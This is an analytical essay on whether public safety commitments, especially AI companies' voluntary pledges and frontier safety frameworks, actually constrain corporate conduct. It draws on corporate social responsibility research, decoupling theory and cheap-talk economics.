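# Whether Public Safety Commitments Constrain What Companies Later Do

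## What is a public safety commitment, and what would show that it constrains a company?

A public safety commitment is a published statement in which a company says what it will or will not do to keep its products or operations safe. An oil company might promise to inspect its pipelines every year, or a clothing brand might promise to buy only from factories with working fire exits. Since 2023, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have made many such promises about testing their models before release, guarding them against theft and, in some cases, halting work on them. Most of these promises are voluntary, meaning that no court or regulator enforces them.

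Optimists hold that a public safety commitment can come to bind a company that does not yet keep it, because pressure from employees and campaigners, and concern for the company's reputation, make it a standard that managers have to meet. Sceptics answer that such commitments are easy to publish and often replace action.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve AI companies' policies, quotes a promise by Meta, the owner of Facebook, to "stop development" if one of its models reaches a "critical" level of risk that the company cannot reduce. Suppose that a Meta model reaches that level, and that a rival with an equally dangerous model carries on. If Meta stopped, it would lose its place in the market, and the public might gain little, since the rival's model would be on sale anyway. Meta could keep its promise, break it, or rewrite the policy. A company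 that foresees this problem can also include a competitor clause, which lets it relax its safeguards if rivals proceed without comparable ones. Optimists expect pressure from staff and outsiders to deter companies from breaking such promises, while sceptics expect companies to abandon them once keeping them would hurt the business.

### The main AI pledges

Four sets of pledges come up again and again in arguments about whether AI companies keep their word.

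- **21 July 2023: the White House commitments.** Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them. They include security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies, among them IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
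- **September 2023: the first frontier safety frameworks.** A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Twelve companies had one by December 2025.
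- **May 2024: the Seoul commitments.** At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this sort. Four more joined later.
- **29 September 2026: the White House accord.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls on models, staff to oversee them, an independent external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, note. It also goes by the name "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed dates for the steps on 3 December.

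### How much a statement promises

Some sentences in these documents are much stronger commitments than others, and companies also make many other public statements alongside them. Among the weakest are risk statements, in which a company tells the public that a danger exists, or how large it is, without promising a specific act. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made one on the day of the accord when he said, "The technology has very real risks." Because he promised nothing in that sentence, Anthropic could not break it later.

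Principles go a little further, since they describe how a company should behave in general. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten of them after talks that King Charles III convened with AI companies, academics and officials. One is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The foundation does not intend them to prescribe a system of regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). A principle can guide a decision, but two honest people can disagree about whether a product meets the standard.

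A non-binding public goal is a result that a company says it wants to reach but does not promise to reach. Such a goal can be worded as a commitment. In 2023 the companies said they "commit" to building AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, from cancer prevention to climate change. This is still a goal, because it is hard to think of any conduct that would clearly violate it.

A dated target is much easier to check. Under the timetable of December 2026, the companies that signed the accord are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. On 1 January, anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name. But the target covers only what it specifies, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no deadline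 has been set for the auditors to finish their work. The timetable also includes a softer goal, also with a date. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, in the White House wording that appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

In an if-then commitment, a company promises to apply a named safeguard if a model reaches a named level of capability. The frontier safety frameworks consist largely of these commitments. The company describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and ties each level to a set of protections. OpenAI, for instance, sets a "High" threshold for biology at models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It promises not to release such a model until it has "sufficiently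 minimized" the risk. Above a higher threshold, "Critical", it requires safeguards even while the model is still in development.

A pause commitment is a company's promise to halt training or release if the required protections are not ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. The wording varies a good deal. Meta wrote that it "will stop", while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

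The strongest promises are those that a law or contract enforces. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and "comply with" it, which makes the commitments a company writes there legally binding. A contract can have a similar effect if a customer insists that it include the promise.

The label on a document does not settle which type it contains. In one remark, House Speaker Mike Johnson called the September accord a statement of principles, a statement of standards and a set of voluntary commitments (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The December dates have caused similar confusion. *UK secures latest AI safety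 pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) calls them binding deadlines but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which fits the known facts better.

### Compliance is not constraint

A commitment constrains a company when the company acts differently from how it would have acted without the commitment. Comparing what the company did with what it promised therefore shows whether it complied, but not whether the commitment constrained it.

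The two can come apart completely. Take three invented software companies, each of which promises to repair reported security flaws within 30 days.

| | Repair time before the promise | Repair time after it | Repair time without it | Kept the promise? | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 25 days | 25 days | 25 days | Yes | None |
| Company B | 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | No | 45 days faster |
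| Company C | 25 days | 25 days | 60 days | Yes | 35 days faster |

Company A promised what it already did, so its perfect record is no evidence that the promise mattered. Company B missed its target by 15 days, but it halved its repair time because of the promise. Anyone who only counted kept promises would rate A above B. Company C's conduct never changed, so a before-and-after comparison would miss the promise's effect, but without the promise, competition would have pushed the company into slower repairs. This kind of constraint is the hardest to see, and it could matter a great deal in an industry where companies race one another.

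Some real companies resemble Company A. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, observed that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised them before. Full compliance with those steps might change nothing. The accord might also stop a company from quietly dropping a practice later, as with Company C, but showing this would require evidence that the company was inclined to drop it.

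A commitment can also be too loosely worded to constrain a company. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the White House commitments of 2023 do not specify how the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model, should affect the decision to release it. A company could therefore run the tests, find a serious hazard, and release the model anyway without breaking its commitment. The commitment might have led the company to test more, but it would not have constrained the release, which is the part most people care about. Any claim that a commitment constrains a company therefore needs to specify which action it constrains.

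Nobody can observe how a company would have acted without its promise, so the evidence that the promise constrained it is indirect. Researchers can check whether conduct changed soon after the promise, or compare companies that made a promise with companies that did not. Internal records and staff testimony may show that managers wanted to do one thing but did another because of a public commitment. All of this evidence can mislead. For example, the companies that sign a pledge may be those that already meant to act, in which case comparing them with the others will overstate the pledge's effect.

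The date of an action also can't show on its own whether a commitment caused it. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, one day before its president signed the accord. If the halt had come a week later, it would have looked like the accord's first success. Because the halt came first, the accord could have caused it only if OpenAI acted in anticipation. OpenAI may also have been responding to its own safety framework, which might have required a halt, or to pressure over a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over that hack.

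A company's sacrifices are more informative than timing. When a company gives up revenue, months of work or a lead over its rivals to do what it promised, something must have outweighed its commercial interest. That could be something other than the promise, such as fear of a lawsuit, but there are fewer alternative explanations.

### Five fates of a commitment

What eventually happens to a commitment falls under one of five headings, and each bears differently on the question of constraint.

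- **Kept at a cost.** The company does what it promised and gives up something of value to do it. This is the best evidence of constraint, provided that no law or other pressure explains the sacrifice.
- **Kept at no cost.** The company does what it promised because it already did so, or because the act suits it anyway. The outcome fits a promise with no effect, and usually says little more.
- **Broken.** The date passes or the condition arises, the company does not act as promised, and it leaves the text as it was. The promise may still have moved it part of the way, as with Company B.
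- **Rewritten.** The company openly changes the text so that the old promise no longer applies. It then pays the cost of revision: whatever it loses, in trust, staff or standing, by openly changing a commitment instead of keeping or breaking it. A high cost of revision can delay or soften the change, and a promise that does this has constrained the company for a time.
- **Never tested.** The date has not come, or the condition has not arisen. Nobody yet knows what the company would do.

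Rewriting matters especially in AI because the safety frameworks allow for it from the start. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve frameworks and found that all of them include terms for their own revision, while only eight include conditions for halting development. Revision can be justified, since the science of testing models is young and a threshold that looked sensible in 2023 may look foolish three years later. But the same terms also give a company a respectable way to abandon a promise that has become inconvenient, and an outsider who sees only the new text will find it hard to tell why the company changed it.

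It is harder to tell whether an if-then commitment has been tested, because the company usually decides whether the condition has been met. Meta's promise to stop applies once a model "is assessed to have reached" the critical threshold. Microsoft rates its models as low, medium, high or critical risk by qualitative judgement, and defends this as necessary flexibility while methods are still being developed. A company under commercial pressure could repeatedly judge its models to be just below the threshold, so that its promise appeared untested when the company had avoided the test.

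The dated steps of the White House accord leave less room for that, because a company either will or will not have an external auditor by 31 December. It is harder to tell whether the accord made the difference, since that depends on whether the company was going to hire one anyway. None of the steps had fallen due in the first week of December 2026, so they too remained untested.

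## How can a promise a company does not yet keep come to bind it?

In 2001 the oil company BP began to advertise itself as "Beyond Petroleum" while its business stayed focused on fossil fuels. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) argues that such a gap between words and conduct can push a company to improve, though critics usually call it hypocrisy and tell the company to change either its conduct or its slogan. The paper is about corporate social responsibility (CSR), the work companies do for society and the environment. It uses "aspirational talk" to mean public statements of ideals or goals that the speaker does not yet live up to. Many public safety commitments fit this description, since companies often promise a safeguard before they have built it.

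### Why an unkept promise might be useful

The argument starts with the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out in 1962 that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I apologise" is making an apology, not describing one. In the same way, a company that says "We will be CO2 neutral by 2030" commits itself by saying so, although it has not yet cut any emissions.

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, use two of Austin's terms to describe the gap between a promise and its effect. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in speaking, such as promising. The perlocutionary effect is how the words then affect the people who hear them. At a wedding the two almost coincide, because everyone present treats the couple as married once the priest has spoken. A corporate promise may take years to have its effect, which depends on employees, customers and campaigners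 whom the company does not control. They may even treat a vague slogan as a promise the company never meant to make.

The argument also draws on Nils Brunsson, an organisation theorist who described hypocrisy as a normal way for organisations to cope with conflicting demands. A company can satisfy one audience with its words and another with its actions. On his account, talk makes action less likely. In his example, an organisation sets up a council for gender equality, which reassures everyone and reduces the pressure to do more. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, accept that this happens but object that Brunsson pays too little attention to what happens later. The council's members may start asking for salary data, and employees may ask why the council exists if nothing changes.

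This is why the three authors think a demand for perfect consistency can do harm. If critics punished every gap between words and conduct, a cautious company would promise only what it already did, like Company A in the earlier example. Critics would then have fewer inconsistencies to point to. The argument is plausible, but the authors do not measure how many worthwhile promises companies hold back for fear of criticism.

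### From first ideas to excuses

*Talk-action Dynamics* distinguishes four "modalities" of aspirational talk, or settings in which people expect different things from it: exploration, formulation, implementation and evaluation. These overlap, and a company can return to an earlier one, even though they look like the phases of a plan. Suppose a clothing brand wants to buy only from factories with working fire exits.

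During exploration, managers and staff discuss what keeping the promise would involve. Nobody expects them to install fire doors at this stage, which makes it easier for them to suggest ideas. The brand might also let its ethics team work separately from its buyers for a while. If the talk goes on too long without results, however, participants become disillusioned and stop contributing freely.

During formulation, senior managers put the ambition into words. They often choose vague wording, such as "we are committed to safe workplaces", because the buyers and the ethics team can both agree to it and the company can later reject a demanding interpretation. Such wording can make people cynical, and it can also have effects the managers did not want. BP's slogan inspired parodies and increased the pressure on the company to phase out fossil fuels. This was a failure of communication for BP,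 but pressure of this kind could also start to bind a company to a loose slogan.

A company begins to act on a promise when people expect it to have consequences. A campaigner might ask a brand for a list of its factories and the date of each inspection. A vague promise is an obstacle at this stage, because nobody can tell whether the company has kept it. A promise can also fail because nobody presses the company, or because the public has heard so many grand ambitions that it no longer expects them to matter. Christensen and colleagues call the second problem "aspirational inflation".

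In evaluation, the company explains the result. If a fifth of the factories still lack exits, the brand might blame its suppliers, describe the project as unfinished, or admit fault and promise again. An excuse fails if the audience has heard it too often, or if they had not noticed a breach, in which case it only confuses them. When people reject an excuse, the company may have to make a firmer promise. When they accept it, the talk has worked as the company intended, which is success in the paper's sense, but the company has escaped the commitment.

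### Who or what applies the pressure?

A promise could affect what a company does through its managers, its staff, outsiders, or the embarrassment of backing down. Several of these can operate at once, but each would leave different evidence.

Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) suggest in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* that managers who publicly endorse a standard may start to follow it to avoid guilt and embarrassment. Psychologists use the term cognitive dissonance for the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. If this discomfort changes how managers act, they should make different decisions even when nobody is watching. But managers can also relieve it by deciding that the company already meets the standard, which leaves the company's conduct unchanged.

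Staff can cite the promise in internal disputes. An employee who wants to delay a product on safety grounds can say that the company has already decided the matter, instead of offering only a personal opinion. Companies also create jobs and departments to handle their promises, and the people who work in them have a reason to stop the company from dropping those promises. Christensen and colleagues cite research at Novo Nordisk, a drug company, where corporate social responsibility managers acted as "internal activists" and changed how other managers understood the company's responsibilities. To confirm that a promise had this effect, a researcher would look for emails or minutes in which someone used its text to win an argument.

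Outsiders can hold a company to its promise with only a copy of it and some view of the company's conduct. Emerald Publishing's summary of Lisa Koep's interviews with CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States quotes an executive who called public statements a "commitment device", meaning a way for a company to bind itself in advance. The remark suggests that some managers want outside pressure, perhaps because it helps them against colleagues who would rather spend the money elsewhere.

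A company can also find it embarrassing to withdraw a public promise, because the withdrawal draws attention. A rival that never made a promise avoids this. Embarrassment can stop a company from giving up an improvement it has already made, but it does not make the company improve. The embarrassment may be less if many companies withdraw their promises together.

### How banks talked themselves into a standard

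Haack and colleagues studied these pressures in project finance, in which banks lend money for large works such as dams, mines and power stations. The banks recover their money almost entirely from the finished project's income, so a campaign that stops a project can cause them large losses. In the early 2000s, campaigners targeted the banks ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB. For example, the Rainforest Action Network attacked Citigroup over fossil-fuel and logging projects, and Friends of the Earth attacked ABN AMRO over palm oil in Indonesia.

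In June 2003 the four banks and six others launched the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for assessing and managing the social and environmental risks of such projects. By May 2012, 77 institutions had adopted it, and from 2006 it covered about 80 percent of the money lent for projects across borders.

One campaigner told the researchers that "merely issuing a press release" was enough to join. Interviewees said that some banks got around the rules by inventing new risk categories to avoid placing projects in the most demanding one, and that others restructured project loans as general corporate loans, which the Principles did not cover. One banker recalled that a bank that had signed up was surprised to hear that it needed to train its project finance staff about the environment.

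To see how the debate changed, Haack and colleagues conducted 42 interviews between 2009 and 2011 and analysed more than 750 documents from 2003 to 2010. They found three competing accounts of the Principles. Banks told a success story about how many institutions had joined. Campaigners told a failure story, in which banks signed up for the sake of their image and changed little. Later, mostly from 2007 to 2010, banks began to discuss the same issues as their critics. They told a commitment story about putting the Principles into practice, promising training, public reporting and new internal procedures.

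Haack and colleagues call the banks' position moral entrapment. By publicly accepting the values behind the Principles, the banks made it hard to reject criticism based on those values. The researchers expect this to lead to creeping commitment, in which a company gradually does more of what it said it would do. One bank employee who handled compliance recalled that bankers first dismissed the campaigners' demand for greater transparency as impossible, but later accepted it. A campaigner described a similar pattern, but added that what the banks eventually offered was "very much watered down".

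Some interviewees also compared the Principles to a Trojan horse, because banks had to hire sustainability specialists to apply them, and these specialists then pushed for changes in other parts of the business, sometimes with outside campaigners. This is an example of the staff route. The story came up often in interviews but only twice in the documents, and some of the people telling it had a reason to favor it, since it made their own work look important.

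Representatives of banks that had refused to join repeatedly said that the Principles "may get out of control". They would have had little reason to worry about this if they had thought the promise would have no consequences. The remark suggests that at least some bankers expected a public promise to lead to further demands that they could not easily refuse.

Even so, the study does not show that the Principles constrained lending. Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of changed practice at individual banks and cannot tell whether criticism caused the banks to talk differently. The share of press articles with a negative tone fell from 65 percent in 2004 to 31 percent in 2010, but journalists may have been responding to the banks' new language. The campaigns also began before the Principles existed, so banks might have changed their lending under that pressure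 even if they had promised nothing.

The Principles gave campaigners a text to quote, but later criticism suggests that the banks' commitment to them grew slowly at best. When the banks drafted a third version, BankTrack, a network of campaign groups that monitors them, complained that the banks claimed to follow a "gold standard" while financing tar sands, coal plants and Arctic drilling. In 2020, seventeen years after the launch, BankTrack published two reports on whether banks and their clients were consulting affected communities and giving them a way to complain. The Law Gazette described these reports under the heading "Compliance failures".

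### When employees stop listening

The staff route works only if employees believe the promise is worth citing. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (Winkler, Etter and Castelló, 2020) explains how a company can lose such employees. When managers announce an ideal, employees compare it with their daily work. If managers keep repeating the ideal as though it were already true, which the paper calls "self-persuasive" talk, the tension between the two persists and employees disengage in a vicious circle.

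The clothing brand's buyers, for instance, may know that head office rewards them for finding the cheapest factory. If the chief executive answers their concerns with another speech about safe workplaces, they may conclude that the promise is meant only for the public. After a few such speeches, they stop raising the problem.

The alternative is "agonistic" talk, which leaves room for disagreement. Managers let employees challenge the ideal and then restate it to fit what responsible conduct means in their jobs. The brand might admit that its bonuses reward the wrong behaviour, change them, and rewrite its promise to cover how buyers choose factories. This creates the virtuous circle by giving people a reason to keep taking part.

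Winkler and colleagues' article is conceptual, so it does not show how often either circle occurs. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, by Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter, provides some evidence that the danger is real. It examines when employees of a cosmetics company with a prize-winning record on sustainability came to see gaps between the company's words and deeds as hypocrisy. Lauriano and colleagues warn that the same aspirations that motivate employees can backfire if the company does not act on them. A strong promise may therefore be riskier for a company whose staff believe in it.

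Letting people challenge a promise is different from letting them revise it. Employees who contest a promise may make it more demanding, but managers could use the same discussion to make it easier to meet. To tell which happened, an outsider would have to compare the old and new texts and see which decisions each would have allowed.

### Easy entry first, scrutiny later

In *A bait-and-switch model of corporate social responsibility* (2021), Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn argue that weak scrutiny can attract companies to a standard (the bait), and that stronger scrutiny, through greater transparency, can later make those companies carry it out (the switch). They therefore dispute that scrutiny should be as strong as possible from the start.

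Haack and Schoeneborn set out an early version of the model in *Exploring the Institutionalization of Corporate Responsibility*. A company has either not adopted the standard, adopted it on paper, or put it into practice. The industry is either transparent or opaque, and in an opaque industry outsiders cannot easily see what companies do. The model is a Markov chain, so a company's chance of moving from one state to another depends on its present state and not on its earlier history. Haack and Schoeneborn compared industries that stayed transparent, stayed opaque, or changed from one to the other in either direction.

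A simplified example with invented numbers follows 100 companies over two periods to show how the last sequence can prevail. At the start, none of the companies has adopted a standard.

- **Transparent throughout.** Companies do not dare to adopt the standard only on paper, because outsiders would notice. One in twenty of those outside puts it into practice in each period. After two periods, about 10 companies have done so.
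- **Opaque, then transparent.** In the first period, 80 companies adopt the standard on paper. In the second, outsiders can see what they do, and one in five of the 80 puts it into practice, which makes 16. One of the 20 companies still outside does the same, for a total of 17.
- **Opaque throughout.** The 80 companies never face scrutiny, and none of them puts the standard into practice.

The opaque start does better here even though four-fifths of the paper adopters still do nothing in the second period. Haack and Schoeneborn also found that it could do better when paper adopters were unlikely to change after the switch. Their result requires that companies rarely go straight from non-adoption to full practice, and that companies under scrutiny rarely abandon the standard once they practise it. They expect the second condition to hold because of moral entrapment.

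Companies that keep the standard can cause the switch, according to the University of Lausanne (2016), where Haack works. Once many others claim to keep the standard too, outsiders cannot tell which ones do, so the compliant companies demand transparency to stand out.

The strategy would fail if scrutiny never arrived, because companies that had adopted the standard only on paper could stay as they were. It would also fail if too few of them acted after the switch. If only one in twenty did, the total in the example would be 5 instead of 17, and transparency from the start would have done better. Companies might also leave the standard as soon as outsiders could see their conduct. The 2021 version therefore assumes that leaving is difficult, and that companies adopt on paper for "hypocritical" reasons, not "opportunistic" ones. Hypocritical companies, in Brunsson's sense, would be those trying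 to satisfy conflicting demands, while opportunistic ones only want to exploit the standard's good name. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart in advance.

The early paper also treats adoption as a sudden choice, when in practice it may be gradual, and says that its model needs testing against real data. The model counts how many companies end up practising the standard but leaves out the harm they do while nobody is watching, an omission that matters more for a dangerous product than for a recycling policy.

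The Equator case also does not entirely fit the model. Under the University of Lausanne's account, campaigners should be sparing with accusations of greenwashing while a standard is new. The Principles were easy to join and weak on disclosure, in line with the model's advice, but campaigners criticised the Equator banks from the beginning and founded BankTrack within about a year of the launch. If moral entrapment occurred there, early criticism may have helped produce it.

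### What would have to be true

Together, these works imply several conditions for a promise to constrain a company that does not yet keep it. Each condition can fail in a way a researcher could observe.

| Condition | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Someone with authority makes the promise in public, in words clear enough to check | Informed observers cannot agree whether the company has kept it |
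| The promise goes beyond what the company already does or would do anyway | The company had met the promise, or firmly planned to, before making it |
| Staff or outsiders can see the relevant conduct and press the company about it | Nobody cites the promise when a decision that it covers comes up |
| People still expect such words to matter | Breaking the promise draws no more criticism than the same conduct by a company that promised nothing |
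| Retreat is costly | The company withdraws or weakens the promise and loses no staff, customers or standing |

If these conditions hold, the company should move closer to its promise than a similar company that faces the same pressure but made no promise. If both change equally, the pressure caused the change and the promise added little. The amount of pressure also matters. *Timely Hypocrisy?* refers to "optimal pressure", but a theory can predict improvement only if it identifies the optimum before a company improves.

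A deeper objection is that the theory can excuse any gap between words and conduct. It can credit any improvement to a company's talk and explain any lack of improvement by saying that the talk has not worked yet. *Timely Hypocrisy?* is open to this charge because it finds potential for improvement in almost everything a company might say. The paper discusses companies that announce ideals, postpone them, avoid questions about their past, or retell that past in a flattering way. It suggests that even evasion can be a hopeful sign, because evasion indicates that the company cares about its reputation.

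They acknowledge that such aspirations may reduce the pressure to act now, as Brunsson predicted, and that a company can always be on the way to its goal without reaching it. In their own examples, the chocolate makers Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms all expressed support for ending child slavery, yet child labour remained part of cheap cocoa production in West Africa.

They reply that critics should tolerate a temporary gap between a company's promise and its conduct only if the company documents its steps, including those that fail, and lets critics help judge its progress. Critics should also negotiate how long the company may take. On this view, rejecting every gap as hypocrisy would only teach companies to keep their ambitions to themselves.

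The reply works for a promise with a deadline and visible intermediate steps. If a company misses them, it can no longer count its talk as progress, and its critics can say so without guessing at its motives. The reply works much less well for an open-ended ideal because, on this view, nobody can settle once and for all how much hypocrisy is acceptable. The company can then ask for more time whenever its critics lose patience.

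## Why might a public promise take the place of action?

A company can gain a good deal from a promise it never acts on. The promise may reassure customers, satisfy a regulator or make a new law look unnecessary. If the company gets these benefits as soon as it publishes the promise, it has less reason to spend money on keeping it.

### Policies kept apart from daily work

Sociologists noticed long ago that many organisations have rules and departments with little effect on what their staff do. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many formal rules exist because outsiders expect them, whereas the usual explanation had been that rules help to coordinate work. An organisation with the expected policies gains legitimacy, meaning that people accept it as proper and competent. This helps it raise money and avoid blame, whether or not the policies work.

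One example is the No Smoking sign. A building's owner needs such signs to avoid a charge of negligence, and they serve this purpose even if nobody enforces the ban.

The policies an organisation is expected to adopt often get in the way of its work, because general rules fit particular cases badly. If it refused to adopt them, it would lose support, and if it admitted that they did not fit its work, it would destroy their value. It could also promise to reform, but Meyer and Rowan consider this only a partial solution, because an organisation that promises to act properly in the future concedes that its present conduct falls short. Optimists about aspirational talk count on this concession, since critics can use it.

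Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations more often keep the policy and let the work go on separately. This lasting gap between formal policy and practice is called decoupling. To avoid exposing the gap, managers set vague goals, leave decisions to loosely supervised professionals, avoid collecting awkward data, and keep inspection to a minimum. Hospitals, for instance, promise to treat patients, not to cure them, and try to ignore their cure rates. Outsiders such as boards and government agencies often help managers do this, because they find it easier to accept a credential than to check what lies behind it. In a company, decoupling could mean having a safety policy, a safety team and an annual safety report, while the product teams choose release dates just as they did before.

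In *Explaining institutional decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac studied large American companies that were under pressure in the late 1980s and early 1990s to show that they kept their managers under control. Many adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Some carried them out, while others left them largely symbolic, even though a buyback is easy to check because the company either spends the money or does not. A promise to test a product "thoroughly" is harder to check, so it should be even easier to leave unfulfilled.

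Companies can decouple policy from practice without anyone lying, so a gap between the two is weak evidence of bad faith. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence decoupling generates is "in no way fraudulent", and that employees who believe in the organisation may work hard behind the scenes to make things run well. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

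Meyer and Rowan expected less decoupling, or separation of formal policy from actual practice, where outsiders can judge the product. Customers and governments can judge a car more easily than a high school graduate's education. Promises to prevent rare disasters also seem hard to judge, since a company can go years without an accident through luck.

### Following the policy and missing its purpose

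A company can also do everything its policy requires without achieving the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means-ends decoupling, to distinguish it from the gap between policy and practice. The White House commitments of 2023 did not rule it out, since a company could run the promised tests and still release a dangerous model.

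Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, looked for both forms among charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. They interviewed the leaders of 200 charities, of which 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some never properly put their plans into practice ("symbolic adoption"). Others made planning a routine with little connection to their main goals ("symbolic implementation").

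Bromley and Powell think the second form, means-ends decoupling, has become more common as outsiders demand more transparency. Organisations respond by making their practices match their policies, even when nobody knows whether the practices work. This leads to more internal bureaucracy, constant reform and less money for the organisation's real purpose. A growing safety department could therefore be a sign of either serious effort or means-ends decoupling.

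Stricter rules may make this problem worse. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, examines voluntary sustainability standards in settings where outsiders struggle to see what companies do or what effect it has. Designers try to stop companies from adopting a standard only on paper by writing concrete, uniform rules with strong incentives. But uniform rules are poorly suited to complicated and varied problems, and they discourage companies from using their own judgement. Measures that increase compliance can therefore make the standard less likely to achieve its goals. Wijen's remedies include encouraging companies to adopt those goals as their own and developing specialised standards for particular settings.

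The same trade-off applies to the promises that are easiest to check. An outsider can confirm that a company hired an auditor by a certain date, but the auditor may examine the wrong things.

### When "we are careful" tells the listener nothing

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what such messages can achieve when the sender knows more than the receiver and the receiver's decision affects them both.

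Suppose an inspector has to decide whether to investigate a firm that is equally likely to be careful or careless. The firm knows which it is. The numbers below are invented and show how much each side values each outcome.

| | Inspector leaves the firm alone | Inspector investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | Firm 2, inspector 1 | Firm 0, inspector 0 |
| Careless firm | Firm 2, inspector 0 | Firm 0, inspector 3 |

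With no further information, the inspector can expect 0.5 from leaving the firm alone and 1.5 from investigating, and so investigates. Suppose the firm first announces, "We are careful." If the inspector believed this, both careful and careless firms would say it, since both want to be left alone. The statement therefore leaves the chance that the firm is careful at 50 percent, and the inspector still investigates. This hurts the careful firm too, because the inspector cannot tell its true statement from a careless firm's lie.

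Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, say that the message is not "self-signaling". A message is self-signaling if the sender wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the general result that if the sender always wants the same one of two responses, cheap talk can convey no information in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

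Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want similar things. Suppose firms' safety ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and the inspector wants to give each firm freedom equal to its safety. Each firm wants 0.1 more than that. If the inspector believed exact figures, every firm would add 0.1 to its own. But firms can truthfully report whether they are above or below 0.3. The inspector then gives those below 0.3 a freedom of 0.15 and those above it 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A firm at 0.2 wants 0.3. Lying would get it 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than the 0.15 it gets by telling the truth, so it has no reason to lie.

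This is a simple case of Crawford and Sobel's main result, that the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the fewer ranges the sender can credibly report. In the example, if firms wanted 0.25 more than the inspector thought right, they could not credibly report anything. A company that would suffer badly from an accident may therefore give a useful warning about its product, while one whose accidents would mostly hurt other people has more reason to exaggerate how safe its product is.

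How much a joint safety pledge can achieve depends on whether each company is better off slowing down when its rivals do. Farrell and Rabin call a promise "self-committing" if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to keep it. If two rivals promise to slow down but each would do better by racing whatever the other did, as in the prisoner's dilemma, neither promise is self-committing and talk achieves nothing. If each would rather slow down as long as the other does, both promises are self-committing. Even then, a company that planned to race would want its rival to believe its promise, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would still help.

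### When lies are costly and trust has to last

The inspector can learn from a firm's claim to be careful if the penalty for lying is large enough. Suppose being left alone is worth $20 million to a firm. If a careless firm expects a $30 million penalty for claiming to be careful, it will keep quiet, and the inspector can believe any firm that makes the claim. If it expects a penalty of only $10 million, it will still lie. If penalties vary so that half of careless firms lie, the claim raises the chance that the firm is careful from 50 to 67 percent. The penalty has to fall on false claims specifically. If every firm paid the same fee to sign a pledge, careless firms would find signing as worthwhile as careful firms would.

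*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats pure cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as opposite ends of a continuum. Companies often use both kinds of message. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, models a sender with one free channel and another in which misreporting is costly. A chief executive's speech and an audited statement differ in roughly this way, so a listener has reason to trust the audited statement more.

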